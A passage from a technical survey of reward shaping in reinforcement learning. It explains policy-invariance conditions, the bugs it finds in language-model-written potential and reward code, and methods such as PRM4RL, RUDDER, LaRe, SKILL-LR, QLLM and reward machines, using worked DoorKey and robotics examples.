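R′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, a′)

This shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. For example, in DoorKey with a fixed goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a state 12 steps from the goal has a value of 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895. A correct step from there earns 0. A turn in the wrong direction, which the agent has to undo, leaves it 13 steps away and immediately earns about −0.018. The agent can therefore judge each action from the next reward alone, without credit having to propagate back from the goal.

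The optimal value function V* is unknown before the task is solved, so the language model has to write a function that rises and falls roughly where V* does.

### Conditions that generated code can break

**The potential must be zero when the episode ends.** Otherwise the term γ^(N−t)·Φ(s_N) remains in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where the episode ends. A language model asked for a progress score will naturally return 1 at the goal, which breaks this condition. If the episode can end only at the goal, this only increases the goal reward. If it can end elsewhere, the extra reward can change the best policy.

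Suppose a pit lies two steps ahead of the agent, right next to the goal, and the safe route takes 12 steps. Falling into the pit ends the episode without a task reward. A score based on straight-line distance gives the goal 1 and the pit 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the safe route earns 0.31 from the task and 0.28 from the leftover potential, or about 0.60 in total. The pit earns 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, so the agent jumps in. (Both routes also lose the same starting potential.)

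Marek Grześ's remedy, published in 2017, is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. The `done` check in the code above does this. If the learner treats a timeout as a real ending, the potential must be zero there too. Some learners instead treat a timeout as an interruption and add the estimated value of the last state. The potential should then stay as it is, because in the shaped task that value already includes −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term.

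**The shaping term must use the learner's discount factor.** The distance term in the first DoorKey program is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no γ. Compared with the correct formula, this adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which is tiny in that program but can matter when potentials are large. Suppose the state before the goal has a potential of 3, and the goal has a potential of 0 and a task reward of 1. Without γ, standing still earns 0 and entering the goal earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent never enters. With γ, standing still forever earns a discounted total of −3, so entering is better by 1, as it is without shaping. The discount factor should therefore come from the training settings and not be hard-coded in the generated code.

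**The potential must depend on the state alone.** Code that also uses the action, or a counter it keeps between steps, falls outside the original theorem. Later work extended the theorem to several such cases:

- Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change over time, provided each state's score is the one that applied when the agent was there. Engineers can therefore improve a potential during a run.
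- Okudo and Yamada prove that the potential may depend on the history of visited states, for example on how many subgoals the agent has reached. A reward machine can keep this record.
- A potential may depend on the action, but the learner must then add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values when it chooses actions.

Even when these proofs apply, the agent may not observe everything the potential depends on. If Φ depends on a key outside the DoorKey agent's 7×7 view, the agent can receive different shaping rewards for the same observation, and this variation looks like noise to it.

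### Repairing an existing bonus

An engineer who has a useful bonus but no obvious potential function to replace it can fade the bonus out. In Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method from 2022, the weight of the shaping term starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, reaching zero after C episodes. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so the final objective is correct, but the bonus no longer helps it learn. The agent also needs enough remaining training to unlearn any bad behavior the bonus encouraged.

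Another option is to give the agent a bonus and subtract it later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a method that subtracts all of an episode's bonuses, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. In DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, these methods kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy, and they sometimes sped up training.

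The results were worse on a harder problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fading and delayed subtraction on an exploration bonus for unfamiliar states in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. None of the repaired versions beat the plain bonus, although the plain bonus isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A new method that changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is best did better. It estimates this from learned value functions, so its guarantee is exact only when those estimates are.

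### Why a safe term can still be slow

Policy invariance applies only to the best policy. It does not guarantee how quickly the agent will find that policy or how the agent will behave if training stops early. Wiewiora's result implies that a bad potential is equivalent to bad starting values, which the agent has to unlearn.

In DoorKey, a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal ignores the wall, so it leads the agent to the wall beside the goal and away from the key. Staying there is not optimal because it brings a small penalty on every step, but the agent may still spend much of its training there.

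A potential that is high only at subgoals is also unhelpful. If the key square has a potential of 1 and the squares around it have 0, the agent earns γ when it arrives and loses 1 when it leaves. Okudo and Yamada found that this simple design worked poorly. They instead used Φ = η·c, where c is the number of subgoals reached so far and η is a constant, so the potential stays high after the agent moves on. They asked people to choose subgoals for two navigation tasks and a robot pick-and-place task. Agents learned faster with the count-based potential than with the simple design, random subgoals or no shaping.

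*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) recommends keeping the maximum potential below the goal reward. If the last state before the goal has a potential of 5 and the goal reward is 1, the agent receives 1 − 5 = −4 for the final step. The best policy still reaches the goal, because stopping short of it gives an even lower return in the long run. But the agent receives a large penalty the first time it succeeds.

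The learning algorithm also affects how much shaping can help. An algorithm that updates from the whole return of an episode uses G_t − Φ(s_t), because the potentials of later states cancel in the sum. Subtracting Φ(s_t) can reduce the variance, but the shaping rewards no longer distinguish one later action from another. Algorithms that update after one or a few steps benefit more, since they use each shaping reward before it cancels.

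### PRM4RL, a potential built from subtasks

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o write the potential. Their system, PRM4RL, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the robot, the objects and the task, laid out as Python classes.
2. It splits the task into subtasks with short names, such as "move to object" and "grasp object".
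3. It writes a function Ψ(s) that returns the number of the current subtask, using conditions on the state. For example, the robot is still on "move to object" while the gripper is more than 0.3 away from it.
4. It writes a function Φ(s) for overall progress. This is usually the number of completed subtasks plus a score between 0 and 1 for the current one.
5. The agent trains on the change in progress plus a success bonus:

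R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + 1[s′ is a success]·r_bonus

The success bonus serves as the task reward. PRM4RL also gives the agent a numerical encoding of the current subtask's name as an extra observation. GPT-4o writes both functions in one interaction, so the system needs neither a search over hundreds of candidates nor a language-model call at each step.

The researchers tested PRM4RL on simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ManiSkill, with five random seeds, and compared it with three alternatives. The first was ELLM, which uses a language model as a planner and rewards the agent for completing subtasks. In this comparison, ELLM used PRM4RL's subtask function. The second was Text2Reward, which supplies the whole reward, and the third was the benchmarks' expert-written dense rewards.

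PRM4RL learned faster and reached higher success rates in nearly all the tasks. The largest gaps were in picking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, where it succeeded almost every time and the other methods stayed below 15%. These results favour the added term over Text2Reward's whole rewards, but PRM4RL also differs from Text2Reward in that it breaks the task into subtasks and tells the agent which one it is on.

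Tests on MetaWorld help separate these effects. Removing the subtask names slowed learning, but the agent still did better than with Text2Reward. When the expert reward replaced the progress reward and the names were kept, performance dropped to about the level of the expert reward alone. The progress reward therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

In one test, the researchers rewarded the agent with Φ(s) itself at every step instead of the change in Φ. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept increasing. As in the corridor, an agent rewarded for its level of progress can collect more reward by staying in a nearly finished state than by finishing. Both versions used the same progress function, so the difference in results came from how the system turned it into a reward.

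PRM4RL does not fully meet the conditions for policy invariance. Its proof follows Ng, Harada and Russell, but neither the proof nor the reward formula sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode. In the example generated code for picking up and moving an object, a finished task has a potential of 1, while the stage just before it can reach almost 3. If an episode ended after 50 steps with γ = 0.99, stopping just short of the goal would leave up to 1.8 in discounted potential, compared with 0.6 for finishing, and the success bonus would have to make up the difference. If episodes run for the 500 steps listed in the training settings, the leftover potential is at most 0.02 when discounted to the first step, which hardly affects the overall plan.

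The same example has other errors that would slow learning even if the ending were correct. In the first stage, the code divides the gripper's current distance to the object by a value labeled as the initial distance. It calculates both from the gripper's current position, so progress stays at zero until the object moves. In the third stage, it divides the distance to the goal by how far the object has moved from its starting point. When the robot has lifted the object 2 cm and the goal is 20 cm away, the stage score is 1 − 20/2 = −9, which is a large penalty for a correct grasp.

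### Potentials from vision-language models

A potential does not have to be code. Müller and Kudenko obtain theirs from a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text. Their method, VLM-PBRS, shows the model pairs of images from training, along with a sentence about the goal, and asks which image is closer to it. A neural network r learns to reproduce these preferences, and the potential is

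Φ(s) = 0 if the episode ends in s, otherwise 0.9·sigmoid(r(s))

The sigmoid function keeps the score between 0 and 1, so the potential always stays below the goal reward of 1. This method uses AI feedback as a potential, and it suits tasks where no one can supply the variables that reward code would need.

The researchers used small models with 8 and 16 billion parameters on four Meta-World tasks and three tasks in a simulated kitchen. The models were not very accurate. Given two images from expert runs, they chose the right one between 48% and 75% of the time, with chance at about 50%. On the Meta-World tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

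The agents still learned faster on every task than with the sparse reward alone, but only slightly faster on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. On the button-pressing task, they also learned faster than with the benchmark's human-written dense reward. They progressed more slowly and less reliably on the kitchen tasks.

Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that also learns a reward from such preferences, by adding RL-VLM-F's output directly to the task reward. RL-VLM-F matched VLM-PBRS on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, where labelling errors rewarded the wrong behaviour. When the labels were no better than chance, adding the reward directly could make the agent perform worse than it did without shaping, while using a potential did not. The two methods obtain their labels slightly differently, but the main difference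 is that RL-VLM-F gives the agent the score itself, while VLM-PBRS gives it the change in score.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Learning was clearly faster at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, agents initially did worse than those trained without shaping. But even when every label was wrong, they eventually learned the task, as one would expect from the theorem if an agent keeps exploring.

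Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately give up policy invariance. They train language models to act in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text-based environments with long tasks. For each task, they use the task description and one successful example to prepare a list of milestones, each with a potential between 0 and 1. They then use a vision-language model, without further training, to judge which milestone the agent has reached.

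Their learning algorithm uses returns from whole episodes, so ordinary potentials would cancel. To prevent this, they calculate the shaping reward with γ but sum the returns with a smaller discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and an agent gains 0.6 of progress and loses it on the next step. Its shaping return is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, whereas ordinary shaping would give 0. The return therefore reflects progress along the way, but it also gives some credit for progress that the agent immediately undoes.

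The method beat training on the final outcome alone in all six combinations of model and environment, with three random seeds per combination. The gains averaged 5.1 percentage points and ranged from 3.1 to 8.3. The largest was in ScienceWorld, where the success rate of a language model with 7 billion parameters rose from 66.4% to 74.7%.

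## Having the model write features and learning the step rewards

When a language model writes a whole reward or a shaping term, it has to set how much each event is worth, and many of the failures above came from wrong amounts. With a latent reward, the model writes only a short list of features, and a neural network learns from the returns of finished episodes how much reward to give each step.

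### Fitting step rewards to an episode's total

The learning step, return decomposition, does not itself need a language model. Let R(τ) be the single reward at the end of an episode τ. The method looks for a step reward r̂(s, a) that makes the following error as small as possible, on average over recorded episodes:

(R(τ) − Σ r̂(s_t, a_t))²

Each episode is one training example, with all its steps as the input and its return as the target. The agent then trains on r̂ instead of R.

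In this example of three DoorKey episodes, we assume for now that whenever the agent opens the door, it goes on to reach the goal and receives a reward of 1.

| Episode | Picks up key | Opens door | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 |
| B | yes | no | 0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |

If only these two events can carry reward, episode A requires key + door = 1 and episode B requires key = 0. The fit therefore gives the door a reward of 1 and the key 0. This is a valid reward, because the agent has to fetch the key before it can open the door. But the fit has only moved the reward from the goal back to the door, so the agent still has to learn that picking up the key leads to opening the door, through the same slow value updates as before.

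*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two other ways to divide the return. IRCR gives every step an equal share, and RRD fits the return using a random sample of the episode's steps, which makes the fit simpler but somewhat less accurate.

### RUDDER, which pays the change in predicted return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict an episode's final return after each step. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. The reward for a step is the new prediction minus the previous one.

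In the example, one of the three episodes succeeds, so the starting prediction is 1/3. The agent picks up the key in two episodes and succeeds in one of them, so the prediction rises to 1/2 when it picks up the key. The prediction rises to 1 when the door opens. The agent therefore earns 1/6 for picking up the key and 1/2 for opening the door.

| Episode | Start | Key | Door | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
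| A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/6 | – | −1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | – | – | −1/3 | 0 |

After a pickup, the agent receives either +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability, so its expected future reward is zero. It can therefore learn the value of the pickup by averaging the reward it receives at that step. With the additive fit, the expected future reward after the pickup is 1/2. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, with exact predictions, the expected future reward is zero after every step. The agent can then compare actions in a state by averaging only their immediate rewards.

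These amounts depend on how the agent currently behaves. Suppose it still picks up the key in two-thirds of episodes but now succeeds in 90% of those. The starting prediction is then 0.6, the pickup earns 0.3 and the door earns 0.1. If the agent picks up the key in every episode, the pickup earns nothing, because the starting prediction already includes it. The network therefore has to keep learning as the policy changes, whereas the additive reward can stay the same.

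Because predictions are never exact, RUDDER adds a reward at the end of the episode equal to the actual return minus the last prediction. The rewards then always sum to the actual return, and with γ = 1 the best policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor. Apart from the constant 1/3 at the start, these rewards equal the task reward plus a potential-based shaping term, where the potential is the predicted return and is set to zero at the end.

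If the last state shows that the door is open, the network can predict the return from that state alone and ignore the pickup. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the changes between consecutive states as input.

On three small artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the methods it was compared with, which included potential-based shaping in one task. The results were more mixed on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to the PPO algorithm gave faster learning on 32 games and a higher final score on 29. According to the paper, the LSTM takes extra time to train and has trouble with very long sequences, and redistribution can create misleading rewards.

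### When the fit gives back the sparse reward

In the three episodes above, opening the door always led to the goal. If reaching the goal can also carry reward, the data don't determine how to divide the reward between the two events. A reward of 1 for the door and 0 for the goal fits perfectly, and so does the reverse.

Suppose there is a fourth episode in which the agent opens the door but runs out of time before reaching the goal, for a return of 0. The only exact fit is now key 0, door 0 and goal 1, which is the sparse task reward again and doesn't help with credit assignment. RUDDER's predictions for the same four episodes are 1/4 at the start, 1/3 after the key, 1/2 after the door and 1 at the goal, so picking up the key still earns 1/12 and opening the door 1/6.

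An additive fit is therefore most useful when the episodic reward is a sum of many contributions that the agent cannot observe separately. For example, a running robot may receive only its total score at the end, even though every stride contributed to it. In DoorKey, a fit that leaves out the goal, or is made with too little data to separate the goal from the door, may be more useful than an exact fit.

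### LaRe step by step

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, combined return decomposition with features written by GPT-4o. Their system, LaRe, has six steps:

1. An engineer gives GPT-4o a short task description and the meaning of each number in the state and action. A fixed instruction asks for a function that returns several "evaluation factors" and uses as little of the state as possible.
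2. GPT-4o writes five candidate programs.
3. It receives all five and writes one merged program that covers their factors, adding any important ones that are missing.
4. A script runs the merged program on states and actions collected at random. If the program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again until the code runs.
5. During training, a neural network (the decoder) turns the features z(s, a) into a step reward f(z(s, a)). It learns by minimising (R(τ) − Σ f(z(s_t, a_t)))² over recorded episodes.
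6. The agent trains on the decoder's rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Steps 5 and 6 alternate, so the decoder keeps learning from new episodes.

The language model's work ends at step 4, before any policy training.

In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the state has 376 numbers. One of GPT-4o's programs reduced them to six features: the height of the torso, its orientation, how steadily it moves, the joint angles, the joint speeds and the size of the torques.

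The orientation feature has a mistake. The simulator describes orientation with four numbers (a quaternion), and the code subtracts the sum of their absolute values from 1. An upright robot facing forwards and an upside-down one both score 0. An upright robot that has turned by 90 degrees scores −0.41, the same as one lying on its back. A complete reward function that gave this term a large weight would penalise the robot for turning. LaRe's decoder can learn to rely on torso height instead if height predicts the returns better.

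### Tests on robots and particle worlds

Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: reaching with a robot arm, walking, running and standing up. They withheld the simulator's step rewards and gave the agent only their sum at the end of each episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. This setup suits an additive fit, since the hidden step rewards add up exactly to the total the agent receives.

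The baselines were the least-squares fit on the raw state, IRCR, two versions of RRD, and Diaster, which divides an episode in two and estimates each part's contribution. All of them used the learning algorithm TD3 with five random seeds.

The second set of tests used the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, in which simple agents move around a plane. In one task they must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and in the other they chase faster prey. Each task had versions with 6, 15 and 30 agents. The researchers added two baselines designed for multiple agents, AREL and STAS.

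LaRe learned faster and reached higher returns than every baseline on both sets of tasks. Qu and colleagues also measured how strongly the individual state numbers and features correlated with the hidden step reward, and how often the generated code ran before any corrections.

| Task | Numbers in state | Features (average) | Correlation, state | Correlation, features | Programs that ran before checks |
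|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover landmarks, 6 agents | 26 | 5.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Chase prey, 6 agents | 28 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 17 | 4.8 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Standing up (HumanoidStandup) | 376 | 5.6 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 40% |

After the checks, 100% of the programs ran, which was guaranteed because the procedure repeats until the code works. This figure doesn't measure whether the features are correct.

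The decoder's rewards were also closer to the hidden ones. On the running task, its average error per step was 0.7, compared with 9.6 for the least-squares fit on the raw state. A smaller set of inputs can help by excluding those that only happen to correlate with success. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for a hidden button that opens a door, in a room with a light switch that is easier to reach. Early on, most successful episodes also have the light on, so a fit on the full state may reward the agent for switching it on. The decoder cannot make this mistake if the code leaves the light out of its inputs.

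When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's code with a neural network trained to compress the state (a variational information bottleneck), performance was much worse, so compression alone did not produce the same benefit. In another test, they removed the decoder and added the features together, learning only whether each should count as positive or negative. This still beat training on the episodic reward, so the features themselves carried useful information about good behaviour.

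GPT-4o's training data may have included the MuJoCo tasks, and perhaps their reward functions. To check whether LaRe depended on this, the researchers invented a task in which three agents have to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe again beat the baselines, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation, although the new task uses the same simple particle world. The prompts also supplied some of the relevant knowledge. For example, the description of the standing-up task included an instruction to avoid excessive torque.

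### Can learned rewards beat the true ones?

Agents trained with LaRe did as well as agents trained on the true step rewards, and better on some tasks. Qu and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4o's features include things the true reward leaves out, such as the humanoid's stability.

That explanation is incomplete, because the decoder learns only to reproduce the true return. A stability feature affects the learned reward only as far as it helps predict that return. If the fit were perfect, the learned rewards in each episode would add up to the true return, and policies would keep the same ranking (apart from discounting). Any advantage must come from how LaRe spreads the reward over the steps, or from errors in the fit that happen to help learning. The experiments do not separate these causes.

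On three battle maps from the strategy game StarCraft II, LaRe beat the other return decomposition methods. But on one map with several types of unit, LaRe and the other methods all did much worse than training on the true step rewards.

### The comparison with model-written whole rewards

In an appendix, Qu and colleagues compare LaRe with a method "inspired by Eureka", in which the language model writes the whole reward function. LaRe did better in every comparison. They argue that a language model can identify the right factors and still combine them wrongly, which fits the weight errors in the DoorKey examples above.

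This is some of the most direct evidence for learning the reward amounts instead of having the model write them. But LaRe had more information, because its decoder learned from the return of every episode, while the policy with the model-written reward never received the task reward. The appendix also does not describe a search like Eureka's, which uses task success to choose and revise reward programs. The result therefore favours LaRe over a reward function that the model writes without feedback, but does not show how LaRe would compare with the best of several hundred candidates.

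LaRe also takes much less compute than a search like Eureka's, because it needs only one training run, plus time to train a small decoder.

### What happens when a feature is missing

Qu and colleagues prove that using features instead of the raw state can reduce the upper bounds on the error in the estimated reward and on regret, the return that the agent loses while it learns. With features, the regret bound grows with the number of distinct feature combinations rather than the number of state–action pairs. In DoorKey with a fixed layout, the agent's position and direction alone give more than 100 states, whereas three yes-or-no features (key held, door open, at the goal) have at most eight combinations.

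The proof assumes that some function f* exists with

r(s, a) = f*(z(s, a))

so the features must contain everything that determines the true step reward. None of LaRe's checks tests this. The proof also covers a table-based method that explores optimistically, not a neural decoder trained alongside TD3. Many of GPT-4o's features, such as torso height, take continuous values, so the number of combinations may not be small. And a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower actual loss.

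The assumption fails if, for example, a robot's true reward at each step is its speed minus the energy it uses, but the code returns only speed. Suppose the robot has two gaits, both with a speed of 2. One uses 0.2 units of energy per step and the other 1.0, so their true rewards are 1.8 and 1.0. The decoder receives the same input for both, so with equal numbers of episodes, its best estimate is 1.4 for each. More data will not improve this estimate, and the learned reward gives the agent no incentive to choose the efficient gait.

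The error can also spread to other features. If the robot learns a slightly faster gait that uses 3 units of energy, its returns will be very low. The decoder can fit these returns only by lowering the reward for high speed, although the energy use caused them.

The agent cannot correct these mistakes because it trains only on the decoder's rewards. Shaping keeps the task reward, and RUDDER adds any leftover return at the end of the episode. LaRe does neither, so a missing feature can change the best policy. An engineer could add a RUDDER-style final reward of R(τ) − Σ f(z(s_t, a_t)), which would restore the true total but introduce another delayed reward.

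A missing feature shows up as prediction error. In the example, episodes of 100 steps have true returns of 180 and 100, but the decoder predicts 140 for both. If the error on new episodes stays this large however much training data the decoder gets, either the features are incomplete or the return is not a sum of step rewards.

The second problem can occur even with a complete set of features. Qu and colleagues tried a version of the running task that gave a single reward if the robot had travelled more than 500 units by the end. No single step causes this reward, so it does not fit the additive model. LaRe still did better than the other methods. Its features probably helped because running faster makes success more likely, but the theory does not cover this case.

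### SKILL-LR, with features for the current subgoal

The same feature can matter at one stage of a task and be useless at another. In DoorKey, the distance to the key is important until the agent picks it up. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, therefore make the features depend on the current subgoal. Their system, SKILL-LR, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several ways to divide the task into subgoals. The researchers train an agent with each and keep the division with the highest average return.
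2. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identifies the current subgoal from an image of the grid.
3. The language model writes several feature programs that take the subgoal as an input. The researchers test them in the environment, and the model chooses one.
4. An LSTM reads the features and predicts the return. As in RUDDER, the agent receives the change in the prediction.

In the first step, a list of three subgoals for DoorKey (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) gave faster learning and a higher average return than a list of five, which added "navigate to key" and "navigate to door". The extra subgoals may not have helped because they end without any visible change in the key or the door, but the experiment did not test this. Both lists were for the same task, so the result is a reason not to assume that more subgoals always give better guidance.

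On the 8×8 version of DoorKey, with four random seeds, SKILL-LR reached a near-perfect success rate well before PPO with the sparse reward, RUDDER, LaRe and a version of SKILL-LR without subgoals. The other methods eventually came close to that rate. In some cases, training on the sparse reward ended with a return about 5% higher than SKILL-LR's. One would expect faster learning and a slightly worse final policy if the learned reward differs a little from the task reward, but four seeds are too few to be sure.

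The second task, Unlock-to-Unlock, has two locked doors and two keys. SKILL-LR learned fastest, and PPO with the sparse reward also trained successfully with all three seeds. LaRe and the version without subgoals each completed only one of three runs, and RUDDER completed none. In the failed runs, the LSTMs became numerically unstable and returned invalid values.

These failures are weak evidence against LaRe and RUDDER, since better training settings might have prevented them. The LaRe baseline also used an LSTM to predict returns, whereas Qu and colleagues fit a sum of step rewards. SKILL-LR had extra information because the researchers trained CLIP with labels from the simulator's internal state, such as whether the agent was carrying the key.

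Shoaeinaeini and Harrison argue that SKILL-LR reduces the variance of the return. However, if an episode's step rewards still add up to its return, redistributing them cannot change the return's variance. It can reduce the variance of the rewards remaining after a given step, which is what matters for credit assignment. They found that results differed less between seeds, but measured this directly only on DoorKey.

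The subgoal labels also had a flaw. If the agent opened the door and then dropped the key, the labelling rule went back to "pick up the key", although the agent no longer needed it. CLIP's label in this case was correctly "go to goal". A reward machine avoids the problem by recording which subgoals the agent has reached.

### Credit among several agents

When several agents share one reward, they also need to learn which of them earned it. If five of six agents reach their landmarks and the sixth stands still, all six receive the same reward.

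LaRe can use the same code to assign credit to individual agents. The feature program and the decoder process each agent's observation and action separately, so each agent receives its own reward, and the fit sums these rewards over all agents and steps. To test how much the separate rewards matter, Qu and colleagues averaged the learned rewards across agents at every step. Performance fell sharply in the particle tasks, so dividing the return only over time was not enough there.

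For the StarCraft maps they used QMIX, a learning algorithm that requires one common reward, so LaRe could not give each unit its own. They suggest this is why LaRe did poorly on the map with several types of unit.

A language model can also assign individual credit without writing code. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask it to compare two successive states from one agent's point of view, assuming that its teammates act as well as possible. A network learns a score from these comparisons, and each agent receives the change in its own score as a reward. In one grid task, two agents have to press two switches to open a door, and the ordinary team reward lets one agent leave all the work to the other. With GPT-4o's comparisons, the agents reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps and learned faster than agents with hand-written individual rewards.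 The researchers used only three random seeds. With Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the method failed on this task but worked on two others.

### QLLM, a model-written function for combining values

Li, Jiang and colleagues took a different approach in *QLLM* (2025). Many multi-agent algorithms learn a value Q_i for each agent and use a neural network, called a mixing network, to combine them into a value for the team. QLLM replaces that network with code from a language model:

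Q_team = Σ w_i(s)·Q_i + b(s)

The code calculates the weights w_i and the term b from the state and does not change during training. It affects how the agents learn from the reward but does not change the reward itself. When the team's value is too low or too high, each agent's value changes in proportion to its weight, so an agent with a weight of 0.6 receives a correction six times as large as an agent with a weight of 0.1.

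The weights should not be negative, because each agent picks the action with the highest Q_i, and with a negative weight that choice would lower the team's value. The general formula allows any weights, so someone has to check the generated code for negative ones.

One language model writes three candidate functions, and a script runs each of them and returns any error messages. A second model then picks the best function by reading the code. The system repeats this for three rounds without training any agents. In tests on four sets of cooperative tasks, mostly with DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, QLLM outperformed seven existing methods. On the StarCraft maps, QLLM took 5.4 hours to train for two million steps, compared with 9.1 hours for QMIX. Part of the benefit on these maps may have come from the prompt, in which the researchers explained good tactics and told the model to give dead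 units a weight of zero.

The function that the researchers publish for a football task appears to contain two errors. In their prompt, the first of three possession indicators means that nobody has the ball, but the code treats it as "my team has the ball". The code also looks up which player has the ball in columns that the prompt describes as invalid.

As a result, the code uses its defensive rule whenever the agents' own team has the ball. This rule gives more weight to players near the ball, and no player's weight can be more than about 2.7 times another's. The bonus for a player carrying the ball towards the goal never applies when it should. QLLM still outperformed the other methods in the football environment, so neither the execution check, the second model's review nor the final results revealed the mistake.

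## Having the model write subgoals as a reward machine

Most of the reward code described so far calculates reward from the current state, sometimes together with the previous one. This fails when the right reward depends on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent has to visit a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, and visiting a triangle doesn't change how it looks. When the agent steps onto the green triangle, the state is the same whether or not it has already visited the red one. Code that uses only the state must therefore give the same reward either way, even though the step is progress only if the agent has already visited the red triangle.

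In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured this problem using a vision-language model that estimates progress from shuffled images of an episode. The task was to reach a triangle and then a circle. The correlation between the model's estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers split each episode at the first subgoal and had the model score the two parts separately.

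A reward machine supplies the missing memory by keeping track of the stage that the agent has reached.

### Stages, events and rewards

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and three colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018. In the simple version that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define, a machine has these parts:

- a finite set U of machine states (the stages), including a starting state u₀
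- a set F of final states
- a set P of conditions that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent holds the key"
- a transition function δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next machine state, where σ is the set of conditions that are true now
- a reward function δ_r(u, σ), which gives the reward for the step

At each step, the environment moves from s to s′, and a separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) outputs σ, the list of conditions that are true. The machine uses σ to update its state and output a reward.

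GPT-4o wrote the following machine for DoorKey as part of ARM-FM, a system described below.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent holds the key | Key held | 0.2 |
| Key held | Agent no longer holds the key | No key | −0.2 |
| Key held | Door is open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Door open | Agent is at the goal | Goal (final) | 1.0 |

In every other case the machine stays in its current stage and gives no reward. If the agent drops the key after opening the door, the machine stays in "door open", which is the case that SKILL-LR's labelling rule got wrong. The labelling function is ordinary code. For example, the check for "agent holds the key" tests whether the agent is carrying an object and whether that object is a key.

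### How the stages help the learner

The agent receives the machine state as an extra input, so its policy is π(a | s, u). In the triangle task, the agent can then head from the same square to the green triangle in one machine state and to the blue one in another. The pair (s, u) contains everything the reward depends on, so standard learning algorithms work without changes. In DoorKey, the agent can also tell from the machine state whether the door is open when the door is outside its 7×7 view.

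Each stage is also a shorter problem, because credit for its actions only has to travel back from the reward at its end. An engineer can also train a separate policy for each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that this often gave the fastest early learning but a worse final result, because each policy learns to finish its own stage as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run back and forth between two points. The separate policies ran at full speed past each point before turning and completed about six laps in 1,000 steps. A single policy, trained with the replay method described next, slowed down before each turn and completed nine.

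That method reuses each experience in every stage. After a real step from s to s′, the program works out what the machine would have done from each of its states ū, and stores one experience for each:

(s, ū, a, δ_r(ū, σ), s′, δ_u(ū, σ))

These extra experiences are valid because the machine does not change how the environment responds to an action, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. Suppose an agent has to deliver coffee to an office but walks in before fetching any. It earns nothing, but when the same step is replayed in the stage "coffee in hand", it counts as a delivery and earns a reward of 1. The agent therefore learns something about how to reach the office before it finds the coffee.

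The method needs a learning algorithm that can use experience from other policies, such as Q-learning or DQN. It adds one update per machine state. On ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, agents with replay learned far faster than agents using ordinary Q-learning, although both received the machine state as input.

Replay helps little in DoorKey. Whether the agent holds the key is already part of the environment's state, so replaying a step taken without the key as if it belonged to the stage "key held" creates a combination that never occurs. Replay also helps less if the agent never reaches a later subgoal by chance. When the cheetah had to pass a series of points and earned a large reward only at the last one, replay worked in some runs and failed in others, while the separate policies learned the task reliably.

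### Potentials calculated from the machine

A machine that pays only on its last transition is as sparse as the task reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore calculate a value for each stage, treating the machine as a tiny task in which every transition takes one step:

v(u) = max over σ of [δ_r(u, σ) + γ·v(δ_u(u, σ))]

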